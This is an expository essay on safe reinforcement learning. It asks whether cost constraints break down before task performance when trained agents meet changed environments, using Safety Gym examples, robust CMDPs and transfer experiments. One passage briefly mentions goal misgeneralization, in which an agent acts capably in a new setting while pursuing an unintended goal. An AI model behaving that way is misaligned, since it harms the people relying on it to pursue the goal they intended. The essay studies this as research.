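# Do safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence under distribution shift?

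## Constrained agents, changed environments and the two ways to fail

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to do a task while keeping the harm they cause below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm or rule-breaking. Trial and error is dangerous on real machines and patients, so most training takes place in simulators, which differ from the environments where the agents are later used. Both task performance and safety can get worse because of this difference, but it is much less clear which gets worse first, or by more.

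*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of test environments for simulated robots. One of the robots, Car, has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Car earns reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new place. The floor also has circular hazards that Car can drive through, but every time step it spends inside one adds 1 to its cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

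Suppose the floor then becomes slippery. Car learned how early to start a turn on a floor with good grip, so the same commands now make it turn too wide. The task and the rule about hazards haven't changed, but the robot could collect less reward, incur more cost, or both.

### Putting a price on harm

Ray and colleagues proposed the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, as the standard way to state such problems, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise build their account of the field on it. A Markov decision process is a model of a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that will

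maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

R(π) is the expected return, the total reward the policy collects in an episode, averaged over many episodes. C(π) is the expected total cost, averaged in the same way. Many authors discount both sums so that later steps count for less. A person has to choose the cost budget, d. Ray and colleagues set d to 25 in all their constrained runs, which allows Car to spend 2.5 percent of its time in hazards. A policy violates the constraint when C(π) is above d. A single step inside a hazard is an unsafe event but not in itself a violation, so a policy that meets its budget may still cause many such events.

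Because the budget applies to the average across episodes, a budget of 25 permits 25 bad steps in every episode, but also nine clean episodes followed by one with 250. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticizes expected-cost methods in general for this reason, since an acceptable mean can hide rare disasters. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations, including stricter ones that require the agent to stay under the limit with probability one in every episode or at every step. The expected-cost version remains among the most popular, partly because it gives cost the same mathematical form as reward, which makes the two easy to add together.

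Most of the agents in this literature learn to respect the budget through a Lagrange multiplier, which works as an adjustable fine. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. With a fixed fine, the designer has to guess: too small, and reckless driving pays; too large, and the agent may learn nothing at all. With a multiplier, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead, and the training procedure moves the fine until the car meets it. In symbols, training looks for

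max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The policy learns from reward minus λ times cost. The procedure raises λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it when the cost falls below d, but never lets λ go below zero.

This works fairly well in the training environment, but it lowers the return. Ray and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with a version that uses a multiplier. Averaged over six tasks with the Car robot, the constrained version kept about 37 percent of the unconstrained return and cut the excess over the budget to less than half a percent of its unconstrained size. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see through a camera, tighter budgets also give lower rewards. *HASARD* also reports that the constant adjustment of λ makes cost swing above and below the budget.

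Two features of the multiplier matter when the floor changes. First, if hazards stand between the robot and its reward, the multiplier falls while the expected cost is below the budget, so training tends to end with the cost close to the budget. The difference between the two is the slack, and a constraint binds when the slack is zero. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), agents on the basic goal task for Car, and for a simpler robot named Point, ended training with an average cost between about 23 and 26, close to the customary budget of 25. Second, the multiplier operates only during training. A finished policy on a slippery floor keeps the behavior it learned, and nothing raises the multiplier again when the cost starts to climb.

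### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the environments an agent trained on and those in which people use it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a convenient way to think about it. Each environment has a context, such as the random seed that generates a game level, a friction coefficient, or the patient under treatment, and a shift is a difference between the contexts in training and the contexts in use. (Confusingly, the survey uses the letters CMDP for "contextual" processes of this kind, which need not involve any cost.)

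The mildest change is a new layout from the same distribution. Safety Gym rearranges its hazards at the start of every episode, so its Car robot can't memorize a route. An agent trained on only a few layouts can still struggle with new ones, because it may have learned quirks of those few.

Changed dynamics are different because the same action now has a different effect, as on the slippery floor. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) treat friction, gravity and mass as hidden parameters, which the agent cannot observe and must infer from the effects of its actions. They note that constrained methods often assume these parameters are fixed. Dynamics also vary between patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained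 agents to recommend insulin and meals to one simulated diabetes patient at a time, then tested them on others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates.

The sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical world, usually combines many such changes with effects that the simulator leaves out. Rare situations, such as the unannounced meals and acute stress that Kwon, Lamp and Feng mention, pose a different problem because the agent has had little or no practice with them, even though they may hardly change the average day.

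Shifts also vary in size, and it matters whether a new friction value falls inside or outside the range the agent trained on. Of the 55 benchmark environments that the 2021 survey catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, 19 varied the dynamics, which include friction, and only one varied the dynamics alone. Researchers in this area had also concentrated on reward. The survey defines its generalization gap as training return minus test return and has no equivalent measure for cost.

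The usual defence against changed dynamics is domain randomization: training across many simulators whose physical parameters vary at random, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. For a constrained agent the problem becomes

maximize the average of R(π, ξ) subject to the average of C(π, ξ) ≤ d,

where ξ stands for one draw of the parameters, and the averages run over all the draws. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, explain why this can understate the danger. Suppose Car trains on three floors and its expected costs are 5 on the first, 15 on the next and 55 on the slickest. The average is 25, so the policy meets its budget. If the real floor resembles the slickest one, the robot will run up more than twice the cost that its designers allowed. And if every simulator omits the same physical effect, no amount of averaging will reveal it.

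### Four outcomes

Judging whether an agent still does its task requires setting a minimum return, much as the budget sets a maximum cost. After a shift, the agent can meet both thresholds, only the return threshold, only the cost threshold, or neither.

| | Cost within budget | Cost over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Return above the task threshold | Competent and safe: Car slows down and still reaches its goals | Competent and unsafe: Car reaches its goals by sliding through hazards |
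| Return below the task threshold | Incompetent and safe: Car spins its wheels and goes nowhere | Incompetent and unsafe: Car skids past its goals and into hazards |

The two ways to fail on safety call for different responses. Operators have a reason to switch off an agent that has plainly lost its skill, but they won't notice a problem with one that still gets results while exceeding its safety limit unless someone measures safety separately.

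Experiments by As and colleagues produced several of these outcomes on real hardware, a fast remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but went far over it in reality. The paper proposes a method called SPiDR, which adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomized simulators disagree about what will happen next. SPiDR policies kept both robots within budget while still doing the task. On the Go1, the ordinary policy lost no more reward than a SPiDR policy, which puts it close to competent and unsafe. On the race car, the ordinary policy often overshot the target, so it lost reward as well. The samples were small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1, but the violations were large.

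Agents can also fail safely, but they do not do so reliably. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on small grids containing a goal and a square of lava, then tested them on new grids. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe. Agents that missed the goal often ended in the lava instead of timing out. Adding a "blocker", a classifier that vetoes actions it rates as dangerous, reduced catastrophes. With more than 100 training grids, however, it also reduced the number of grids the agent solved, probably because it vetoed too many actions.

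In that experiment, touching lava ends the episode, so no agent can reach the goal and cause a catastrophe in the same run. The benchmark's design therefore rules out competent but unsafe behavior within an episode, whatever the agent has learned. Safety Gym allows such behavior because its hazards do not stop the robot, which can enter one and still reach the goal.

### Three claims in one

The statement that safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence can mean at least three things.

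- The threshold claim: as a shift grows, the agent crosses its safety limit before it drops below its task threshold.
- The rate claim: a given shift worsens cost by more than it worsens return.
- The frequency claim: of all the failures that follow a shift, capable but unsafe behavior is the commonest.

The threshold claim can hold when the rate claim fails, and the reverse. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and the task requires a return of at least 18. If an agent with no slack goes from a cost of 25 to 26 while its return falls from 24 to 20, it exceeds its budget but can still do the task, as the threshold claim predicts. However, its return has fallen by about four times the percentage that its cost has risen, contrary to the rate claim. If an agent with plenty of slack goes from a cost of 5 to 20 while its return falls from 24 to 17, its cost has quadrupled, as the rate claim predicts,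 but it fails the task while staying within budget. The frequency claim also depends on which shifts occur in practice. If agents become unsafe only slightly before they become incompetent, and most real shifts are large, then most failed agents will be both unsafe and incompetent.

Opponents of the general statement therefore often object to different parts of it. Some deny the threshold claim because they expect the task to fail first, since reaching a goal takes a long run of correct actions and a stalled robot enters no hazards. Others deny it only for some agents, because a policy trained well inside its budget can get worse without exceeding it. The objection to the rate claim is about measurement. Reward and cost come in different units, so a percentage of one may not be comparable to a percentage of the other.

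The diabetes experiments give some support to the view that skill and safety fail together, which is mainly an objection to the frequency claim. Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested eight constrained algorithms, taking as typical limits a risk index below 5 and blood glucose within the target range more than 80 percent of the time. Seven of the eight met both limits on average on the training patients, but all seven missed both on unseen patients, where time in range fell from 83–89 percent to 74–78 percent. The eighth performed poorly even on the training patients. But keeping glucose in range is both the task and most of the safety requirement in this setting, so the two measures could differ little. A robot that can save time by crossing a hazard is a fairer test of whether skill and safety fail together. The frequency claim is also the one closest to the worry in AI alignment about goal misgeneralization,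 in which a trained agent acts capably in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

Contrary to all three claims, Ray and colleagues conjectured that constraints should transfer better than rewards, because a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, while a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but it concerns whether the rule still applies when the task changes. On the slippery floor, the task and the rule stay the same, but the policy that learned to follow them may no longer suit the environment.

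## The case that safety gives way first

Researchers on robust constrained reinforcement learning try to build agents that satisfy constraints even when the real environment differs from the simulator. Most of them expect the opposite of what Ray and colleagues conjectured. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how such a mismatch affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints. By 2024, the risk of violating constraints under mismatch was a standard premise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) states that a policy that does well in a simulator "may easily violate constraints that were originally satisfied during training".

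Some of this worry is that violating a constraint can matter more than losing reward. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list two results of a mismatch, lost reward and "more importantly constraint violation". Their example is a drone that runs out of battery and crashes. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, call robustness "equally (if not more) important" for constraint costs. But a crash can matter more than a late delivery without being any more likely, so neither remark supports the threshold claim or the rate claim. The arguments that might support those claims concern how constrained agents are trained.

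### A budget with nothing left in it

A constrained agent has a reason to use its whole cost budget whenever incurring more cost brings more reward. Suppose Car can drive carefully, for a return of 16 at a cost of 5, or fast, for a return of 28 at a cost of 45. With a budget of 25, it can drive fast in at most half its episodes and carefully in the rest, for an average return of 22 and an average cost of 25. Driving fast less often would lower its average return by 0.3 for every unit of average cost it avoided.

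Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If every policy that maximizes reward without the constraint would exceed the constraint's limit, then every optimal constrained policy is exactly at the limit. If a policy were below the limit, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimal policy would increase its reward. A small enough amount would keep the mixture within the limit, so the original policy couldn't have been optimal.

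Suppose a slippery floor raises Car's cost by 8 percent and lowers its return by 8 percent. Cost goes from 25 to 27, which is over budget. Return goes from 22 to about 20.2, still above the 18 that the task requires. Cost was already at its limit, but return could fall by 18 percent before Car failed the task, so any shift of this kind below 18 percent leaves Car competent but unsafe.

As and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an agent chooses one action and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of cost at every step, and the other gives neither. The agent's best action leads to the rewarding state with probability ½ + ε in the simulator and ½ + 2ε in reality, and the budget equals the simulated cost. With ε at 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the budget is 4.95 and the real cost is 5.4. The return also rises from 4.95 to 5.4, so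 the agent exceeds its budget while doing better at its task. This happens for any positive ε, but the excess shrinks with ε and is only 0.009 when ε is 0.001.

That is the main weakness of the zero-slack argument. It puts the agent at the edge of its budget, but doesn't tell us how fast cost rises beyond the edge, so it supports the threshold claim and not the rate claim. The slippery floor, after all, changed Car's cost and return by the same percentage. As and colleagues also derive a bound on the damage:

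real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D.

Here γ is the discount factor, D is the average distance between the simulators' predicted next states and the real ones, and L measures how sharply expected future cost changes between neighboring states. The same derivation works for return, with a different L, so it gives no reason to think cost is more fragile than return unless expected cost changes more sharply from state to state than expected return does, as it might at the edge of a hazard.

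Agents don't always end up with zero slack, either. If the fastest route avoids every hazard, the constraint doesn't bind. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that in that case a small error in the estimated environment leaves the policy within its limit. Fan and colleagues add that their theorem covers all possible policies, including some that a given neural network may be unable to represent, and that standard training methods often stop short of the limit. Researchers also create some of the zero slack themselves. For example, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) sets the cost limit in each of its test environments so that the constraint binds. This is a demanding test of safety methods, but benchmarks built this way will overrepresent the agents to which the argument applies.

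However, an agent that stays well within its safety budget in training can still exceed it after a shift. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid with a short path past some obstacles and a longer, safer one. Every move succeeds during training, so the short path uses none of the cost budget of 0.2. Once moves can slip, the short path may exceed that budget. Mankowitz and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated walker. Its multiplier fell to zero in training, a sign that the constraint was no longer restricting it, yet it broke the limit when they changed the length of its thighs. Since agents like these have budget to spare in training, a steep rise in cost has to explain their failures.

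### What an average lets through

An agent trained across several simulators can also meet its cost budget on average while exceeding it in one of them. In the earlier example of three floors, Car's average cost met the budget of 25, but its cost on the slickest floor was 55.

Averages can also hide poor returns. Returns of 26 in one simulator and 14 in another average 20, which is above the task's minimum of 18, even though the agent fails the task in the second. Averaging alone therefore gives no reason to expect safety to fail first. The reason is that training raises average return as far as it can, often well above the minimum operators need, but allows average cost to rise to the limit. If average cost is at the limit and the simulators differ in cost, at least one simulator must exceed it.

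So the averaging argument depends largely on zero slack. An agent with an average cost of 12 might have a cost of 5 in one simulator and 19 in the other, and satisfy the constraint in both. With averaging, though, an agent can violate its constraint in the real world even if one of the simulators matches it perfectly.

### Fewer accidents, less to learn from

As training succeeds, it also produces less evidence about harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic for simulated four-legged robots. This network predicts whether a robot will avoid failures such as falls over the next several steps, and they use its predictions to correct risky actions. As the robot improves, it fails less often, and safe examples come to dominate the critic's training data. The critic may then forget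 earlier kinds of failure and generalize worse under a shift. Reward data don't usually become scarce in this way, because a walking robot earns reward at nearly every step.

Suppose the robot falls in one episode in 20 early in training and one in 2,000 later. Ten thousand episodes would contain about 500 falls at the early rate and about 5 at the later one. The relative error in the estimated fall rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of falls, so it grows from about 4.5 percent to about 45 percent. The agent's estimate of its fall risk could therefore be much too low even while its estimate of average return remains precise.

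This argument and the one about zero slack apply together only when the budget is tiny, such as one fall in 2,000 episodes, although people would set that sort of budget for serious harm. A Car agent that uses its whole budget of 25 spends 25 steps of an average episode in hazards, so it has plenty of cost data.

Engineers can also partly offset the shortage of unsafe examples. Ju and colleagues store these examples separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses recorded datasets with few or no unsafe examples. Its method learns a dynamics model from the data, has a language model write a cautious cost function, and simulates what could have happened next. Cost data is thus scarce partly because of how people collect and store it. Neither remedy is complete, though. Stored falls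 come from earlier, clumsier policies, and a fast robot on a new surface may fall in ways that none of them did. Simulated accidents are only as realistic as the dynamics model, which may be poor near hazards.

### Buying slack back

If the trouble is that the agent uses its whole budget in training, an obvious response is to train it on a smaller one. The table shows what happens if Car's real limit stays at 25 but its designers lower the training budget, again assuming that a shift raises cost and lowers return by the same percentage.

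| Training budget | Return before the shift | Shift that breaks the real limit | Shift that fails the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.0 | any | 18% |
| 22 | 21.1 | 14% | 15% |
| 20 | 20.5 | 25% | 12% |

With a training budget of 20, the task fails first, although the robot and the floor are the same and only the designers' choice of budget has changed. Cutting the budget by five units lowers the return by 1.5, at the exchange rate of 0.3. That rate is the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, and *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses the multiplier in the same way to analyze how the best achievable reward varies with the budget. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that, when the environment doesn't change, training on a slightly tighter constraint can eliminate violations for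 a small loss of reward. To this extent, the threshold claim describes how people set budgets rather than how agents learn.

Defenders of the claim can reply that nobody knows the right margin before deployment. In the bound above, the necessary margin is the term containing L and D. As and colleagues point out that both can be estimated only with data from the real system. Their method, SPiDR, uses disagreement among simulators instead, but someone still has to choose its weight. According to *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, that weight had to be tuned for each production environment.

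*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) gives an example from real hardware. In simulation, the researchers limited robotic grippers to 2 centimeters of sideways movement, which kept the force on a component's handles below 30 newtons. On the physical robots, they found that the simulation did not include a coupler in the gripper, so policies that looked safe could damage the parts. They prevented the damage by cutting the limit to 1.5 and then 1 centimeter, with another 200,000 training steps each time, but they had no way to choose the tighter limit until they knew about the coupler.

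A very large margin isn't a solution either. If the slippery floor doubled every cost, Car would need a training budget of 12.5. Its return before the shift would then be 18.25, and a drop of less than 2 percent would make it fail the task. If the floor multiplied costs by more than five, even careful driving would break the limit. A large margin may also keep the agent out of places that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality.

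I find the defenders' reply persuasive only in part, since the safe margin for return is just as unknown.

Designers seldom have to choose that margin, however, because training already pushes return as far above the minimum as it can. They have to set a margin for cost deliberately, and doing so lowers return. The asymmetry is therefore avoidable when engineers can bound the damage in advance and the task can tolerate a lower return. Otherwise they have to guess, and the loss of return tempts them to guess low.

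### Planning for the worst environment

A robust CMDP turns this worry into a training problem. The designers choose an uncertainty set P, which contains every environment that they think could turn out to be the real one. Training then looks for the policy that will

maximize min over p in P of R(π, p), subject to max over p in P of C(π, p) ≤ d.

The policy is scored on its return in the environment where return is lowest, and its cost must stay within budget in the environment where cost is highest. In the three-floor example, the relevant cost becomes 55 instead of 25, so the policy fails during training rather than in use. Mankowitz and colleagues also define a version that considers the worst case only for cost. They recommend it for domains where changes are expected to affect constraints much more than return, which suggests they see this asymmetry as a feature of some domains rather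 than a general rule.

The formulation can also account for scarce data. Russel and colleagues let the transition probabilities for each state and action deviate from their estimates by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so with a hundredth of the data, the permitted deviation is ten times as large. If an agent rarely goes near a hazard, training therefore has to allow for a wide range of outcomes there.

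The minimum and the maximum in the formula can occur in different environments. A sticky floor might give Car its worst return, because Car would reach few goals, but also keep it out of hazards. A slick floor might barely affect return but double the cost. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two states. The agent earns reward in the first and credit towards its constraint in the second, and the probability that an attempt to leave the first state fails is uncertain. The lowest probability is worst for reward, and the highest is worst for the constraint.

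*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) uses a separate worst case for the objective and for each constraint. Russel and colleagues object to separate worst cases because reward and cost come from the same environment, and they suggest using whichever worst case matters more. This is less cautious, because designers who put return first would prepare Car for the sticky floor and could miss the danger of the slick one.

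In an ordinary CMDP, a Lagrange multiplier λ lets reward minus λ times cost act as a single reward. Wang and colleagues note that this no longer works when the worst cases for reward and cost come from different environments. In the two-state example, suppose the uncertain probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent needs a credit of 0.1. The best achievable return is then about 1.73 by the formulas of Ma and colleagues, but the multiplier version gives about 1.75, which no policy that meets the constraint can reach.

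Because safety and task performance have different worst cases, which fails first depends on the direction of the shift. As the floor gets slicker, Car may break its budget long before it fails the task, but as the floor gets stickier, Car may fail the task without breaking its budget. The arguments that safety fails first apply to shifts that raise cost, and they don't establish how common those shifts are.

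A robust policy's guarantee also covers only the environments in P. Mankowitz and colleagues chose these environments by hand, with three altered versions of each task, and describe this as common practice. A set that is too small may leave out the real environment, and one that is too large may make the agent needlessly cautious, as seems to have happened with their walker, whose robust versions ended up far below the cost limit. So choosing the set requires much the same guess about an unknown environment as choosing a margin.

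## The case that the task fails first, or that both fail together

An agent uses the same legs, sensors and learned predictions to do its task and to avoid harm. If a new environment disrupts any of these, the agent may lose both abilities at once. If avoiding harm is the simpler job, it may lose the task first. The arguments for safety failing first mostly concern a different case, in which the agent keeps its skill but loses its restraint.

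### One body for both jobs

A walking robot that falls stops earning reward for walking and probably also breaks any limit on falls. In the bound that As and colleagues derived, the same prediction error, D, can likewise worsen both cost and return.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies one such cause in a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The researchers train a navigation policy on a simplified model of the drone, then pass its commands to a low-level controller that has to make the full drone follow them. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of a safe flight. The bound depends on how closely the controller tracks the commands, how far off it is at the start and how much the commands vary. In the experiments, controllers that tracked the commands more closely preserved more of the safety learned in training.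 The bound covers only safety, but a drone that follows its commands badly will also have difficulty reaching its destination.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), simulated robots lose a limb and later get it back. After these changes, reward dropped for every method, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm designed to satisfy the safety constraint at every training update, had to re-establish safe behavior. In *ASPECT* (2026), a policy tested in a changed setting without retraining lifted 2.8 objects on average and broke 4.6.

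Harm also accompanies failure in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that 15 to 37 percent of episodes were unsafe failures, depending on the model, while 6 to 12 percent were unsafe successes. One model, OpenVLA-oft, succeeded in 48 percent of episodes. More than a quarter of its failures were unsafe, compared with an eighth of its successes. These figures seem to come from the benchmark's ordinary scenes, so they show how often skill and safety fail together but not how distribution shift affects either.

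A shared cause can still produce an agent that looks competent and unsafe on average. Suppose the slippery floor makes Car crash in 5 percent of its episodes, each with a return of 0 and a cost of 100, while the other episodes keep a return of 22 and a cost of 25. Average return falls to 20.9, still above the required 18, but average cost rises to 28.75, over the budget of 25. All the added harm came from episodes where Car failed its task. The shared-cause argument therefore counts against the frequency claim if people classify single episodes, but it doesn't refute the threshold claim for an agent with no slack in its cost budget.

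Skill and safety also have some separate causes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compares robot models on simulated household tasks. Across one group of models, the success rate rose from 43.1 to 81.9 percent while the safety score stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 percent. If a lack of skill were the main source of harm, the more successful models should have been safer.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) also separates safety from task success, this time under a shift. When the researchers changed colors or lighting, average success fell by at most four percentage points for both ShieldVLA and SafeVLA. In one comparison, however, SafeVLA's accumulated safety cost rose by 1.19, while ShieldVLA's fell by 0.49. The paper's explanation is that ShieldVLA's safety critic becomes more pessimistic when images look unfamiliar, whereas SafeVLA relies on a multiplier fitted to the costs seen in training. So a change in what a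 robot sees can affect safety substantially while barely affecting task success, and whether safety improves or worsens depends on the training method.

### Fifty right moves or one stop

The case for the task failing first is that errors compound. If a task needs n correct actions in a row, each is correct with probability r, and errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability rⁿ. Safety may require much less, perhaps only that the agent recognizes one danger and stops. The table shows the effect of a shift that lowers r from 0.99 to 0.97.

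| What the agent has to do | r = 0.99 | r = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Get 50 steps right | 61% | 22% |
| Handle one danger | 99% | 97% |
| Handle five dangers | 95% | 86% |
| Get 50 steps right, with one retry at each | 99.5% | 96% |

Suppose operators require a success rate of 50 percent and tolerate an unsafe event in up to 5 percent of episodes. With one danger per episode and no retries, the shift drops the agent below the required success rate but leaves it within the safety limit. This is a clear counterexample to the threshold claim but a less clear one to the rate claim, because unsafe episodes have tripled, from 1 to 3 percent, while success has fallen by about 64 percent.

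In the last two rows, safety fails first. An agent that meets five dangers and can retry its task steps still succeeds 96 percent of the time after the shift, but 14 percent of its episodes are now unsafe. Many tasks do allow retries. Car can circle back to a goal it missed, but it can't undo a collision. The argument therefore applies best to tasks with many steps, few chances to retry and few dangers. Retries help less when errors aren't independent, for example when a slippery floor causes the same bad turn every time.

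The shield that Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues built for hidden changes in friction, gravity and mass comes close to the "one recognized danger" of this argument. The shield filters the policy's actions before they reach the robot. It infers the current physics from recent movements, samples several candidate actions, predicts where each would lead and blocks those that end too near a hazard. It usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors compound over longer predictions. The researchers trained agents with physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with extra obstacles and parameters from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5.

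The shield mostly remained stable in these tests. Combined with a training method that steers the policy away from high-cost regions, it kept cost low and return high on all the tasks. Short-range safety checks can therefore keep working under distribution shift, though in this case task performance held up too.

The same paper proves that if a safe action is always available, the long-run share of unsafe steps is no larger than the failure rate of the shield's predictions, which the researchers set at 2 percent. These errors accumulate but do not compound. Still, 2 percent of a 1,000-step episode is 20 unsafe steps.

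### When stopping doesn't help

All this assumes that the agent can stop and that stopping is safe. If Car skids into a hazard and stalls there with 500 steps left, it adds 500 to its cost. If that happens in 5 percent of episodes, stalling alone uses up the budget of 25. A robotaxi that stops in a live lane to avoid a crash may cause one. In diabetes treatment, insulin keeps lowering a patient's glucose for hours after the agent stops recommending it.

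Insulin also illustrates a delay between mistake and harm. The length of such a delay can be calculated for a simulated car in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025). The car drives at a constant 1 meter per second and can only steer, by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 meters. Suppose it heads straight for the center of a circular danger zone with a radius of 0.5 meters. To stay out, it must start turning at least √(1.3² − 0.8²), or about 1.02 meters, from the center, which is roughly half a meter, or ten of the simulator's time steps, before the edge.

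After that point the car is bound to enter the zone, although nothing bad has happened yet. A safety filter for this car has to predict at least ten steps ahead, and its errors can compound as a task policy's do. When the car started from 250 positions where it could still avoid the zone, the filter that Agrawal and colleagues propose kept it out only 92.4 percent of the time, even though the car's dynamics had not changed.

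### Safety components that transfer

If avoiding harm is often simpler than doing the task, what an agent learns about avoiding harm should carry over to new tasks, as Ray and colleagues conjectured. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) tested this in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, using SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles whose cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent either removes unwanted cells (the "prune" task) or builds patterns in marked squares (the "append" task), and it should disturb the rest of the grid as little as possible. Some levels stay still until the agent acts, and others keep changing by themselves.

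Miret and colleagues first trained a safety agent whose only aim was to avoid side effects. They then froze it and trained new agents on other tasks to minimize

task loss + β × distance between the two agents' action probabilities.

The weight β sets how strongly the safety agent influences the new one. In the hardest tests, the researchers changed both the task and the type of level, for example by moving a safety agent from append levels that are still to prune levels that change. They measured task performance and side effects on 100 levels not used for training.

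On still levels, the frozen safety agents worked as well as ones trained alongside the task. On changing append levels, they roughly matched a baseline that subtracts side effects from the reward, but agents trained from scratch finished sooner and did slightly better at the task. The researchers selected policies by their episode length on these same test levels, which may slightly inflate the task results.

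He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, reused a cost function instead of an agent. They found that CPO and a Lagrange-multiplier method still caused violations in Safety Gym with the cost limit set to zero, so they searched for an extra cost to add to the original one. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that received only the robot's hazard readings. They trained agents with 50 candidates, kept the best tenth, altered those at random and repeated the process. The best cost function found penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, which in effect adds a safety margin.

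He et al. ran this search on one task, in which the Point robot drives to a goal among hazards. They then used the resulting cost function in settings where the robot had to push a box or avoid solid pillars. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations in those settings and with the Car robot, though their return was lower. Neither algorithm reached zero on the new tasks and obstacles without it. The cost function depends on Safety Gym's own sensors, so its success there is weak evidence about other environments.

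Both experiments show that people can separate safety knowledge from one task and reuse it in another. But the researchers trained new task policies in every setting, so neither experiment shows a trained agent keeping its constraint while losing its skill.

SCARED, the method Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this retraining. The agent's network stays fixed after training, and the agent adapts by taking the record of its earlier episodes as an input. SCARED penalizes only episodes that exceed the budget, so staying under it in one episode can't offset exceeding it in another. In one test, SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and can see only its own position. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a hidden goal, which ends the episode, and each step onto an obstacle counts 1 toward the budget. In training, goals and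 obstacles cluster near the center of the grid, where the agent starts, but in testing they cluster near the edges.

Over successive test episodes, return rose and cost fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. A follow-up paper, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), reports averages for SCARED on the same kind of test, with budgets spread evenly from 1 to 15. The mean cost was 1.66, far below the mean budget of 8, but the mean return was 0.62, so the agent reached its goal in only about 62 percent of episodes. Here safety held up better than task performance. But we can't tell from the averages how much of the shortfall the shift caused, because goals near the edge are also farther away. The agent also learns where the obstacles are by stepping on them and receiving a cost signal, which many machines wouldn't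 receive in use.

A rival method in the first of these papers had less success. It imitates the learning histories of other safe agents. On a simulated four-legged robot with unfamiliar target speeds, task performance and safety both worsened, with return falling and safety cost rising from episode to episode. On navigation tasks with moved obstacles, the method's return improved but its safety cost did not fall.

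Learned safety often transfers only in part:

- In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), frozen safety knowledge from one task helped agents satisfy the constraint on another sooner, but agents that learned it afresh ended up better, because danger arose in different states.
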